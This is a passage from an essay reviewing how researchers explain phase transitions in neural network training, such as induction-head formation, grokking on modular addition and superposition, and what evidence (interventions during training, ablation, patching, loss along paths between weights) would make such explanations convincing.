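Barez and colleagues describe a cleaner example from work on language models, although it concerns a transition during training rather than a boundary between training conditions. An induction head normally gets the previous token from an earlier layer, but Olsson and colleagues built this information directly into the attention computation. One-layer models then learned in context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the transition earlier. Changing how easily the head can form gives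 better evidence that its formation causes in-context learning than removing it from a finished model, which would show only that the model uses the head at that point.

Directly comparing networks on either side of a boundary could strengthen the test of internal change. Researchers can move in a straight line from one network's weights to another's and record the loss along the path. Barez and colleagues report a conjecture that two networks use different mechanisms if the loss rises, even after researchers have reordered interchangeable neurons. For this method, researchers would not have to choose a circuit in advance. If the loss does not rise, however, the networks may still use different mechanisms.

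An explanation of a sharp boundary can be correct even if the internal change is gradual. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually but together produced a sudden improvement. Someone measuring a single head would have seen no abrupt change, even though that head contributed to the improvement.

### What machine-learning researchers ask for

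Zhong and colleagues treat the phase diagram as a goal in itself, arguing that interpretability should characterize "algorithmic phase spaces, not just single algorithmic solutions." Small changes in training conditions can lead to a different algorithm, they argue, so an analysis of one network may not apply to the next. They also distinguish their boundary from most others in machine learning because performance is perfect on both sides and only the internal computation changes. This makes the boundary harder to detect but, in their view, closer to a phase transition in a physical system.

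The goal is still distant even for modular addition, because Zhong and colleagues did not explain the networks without circular embeddings. They also left open how to classify unfamiliar algorithms systematically, and a phase diagram of algorithms can include only those that someone already knows how to recognize.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes that empirical curves alone rarely explain why a threshold appears, and that an order parameter is most convincing when it is not the performance measure being explained. Zhao's list of evidence for a claim that a new mechanism has emerged includes a circuit that predicts the ability, an ablation that removes it, a patching experiment that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold.

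This list overlaps with the four tests but differs on intervention. Ablation switches off part of a finished network, and patching inserts activations from another forward pass. Both can show that a circuit produces an ability, but not why training produced the circuit on only one side of a phase boundary. To show that, researchers have to intervene during training.

Zhao also suggests that if changing weight decay affects when grokking happens but not final accuracy, regularization late in training is probably important. That inference is reasonable but weak, because theories that propose different mechanisms predict such a shift.

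The book's phase diagram for superposition is a drawing, not the result of a sweep, and Zhao calls it a "conceptual map". According to its caption, dense features push a network towards superposition. The accompanying text says the opposite, that frequent features get cleaner directions, as in the model of Elhage and colleagues. By "dense", the caption may mean that there are many features per dimension, but readers can't tell from the drawing. In a sweep, the experimenter would have to define density before training the first network.

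In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, to become the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability to become its biology. They say the theory should predict coarse quantities accurately and leave out detail that gives no insight, and theories of phase boundaries fit that description well. They also want the theory's assumptions about weights and dynamics to follow eventually from first principles. Varma and colleagues assume two competing circuits, and Nguyen and Reddy assume the form of their minimal model, so both explanations are unfinished by this standard.

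Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. Nearly all the networks in these phase diagrams are small, and some are handcrafted. An explanation that passed every test on modular addition might therefore describe only an exception. However, Simon and colleagues also value solvable models for the intuition they provide about larger systems.

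Jeffares and van der Schaar judge explanations by their usefulness beyond the original puzzle. They argue that grokking has little direct relevance to practical training, so explaining it in isolation may only solve a puzzle. They still think it is worth studying as a test of broader theories, and they recommend that researchers record their predictions before an experiment (preregistration). They count Prieto and colleagues' improved softmax function among the benefits of grokking research.

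Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge that two explanations may be equally accurate but not equally useful. An inaccurate explanation can also be useful. Pracher and colleagues' formula for the number of steps could help someone decide how long to train a network, even if their account of how its features change turned out to be wrong.
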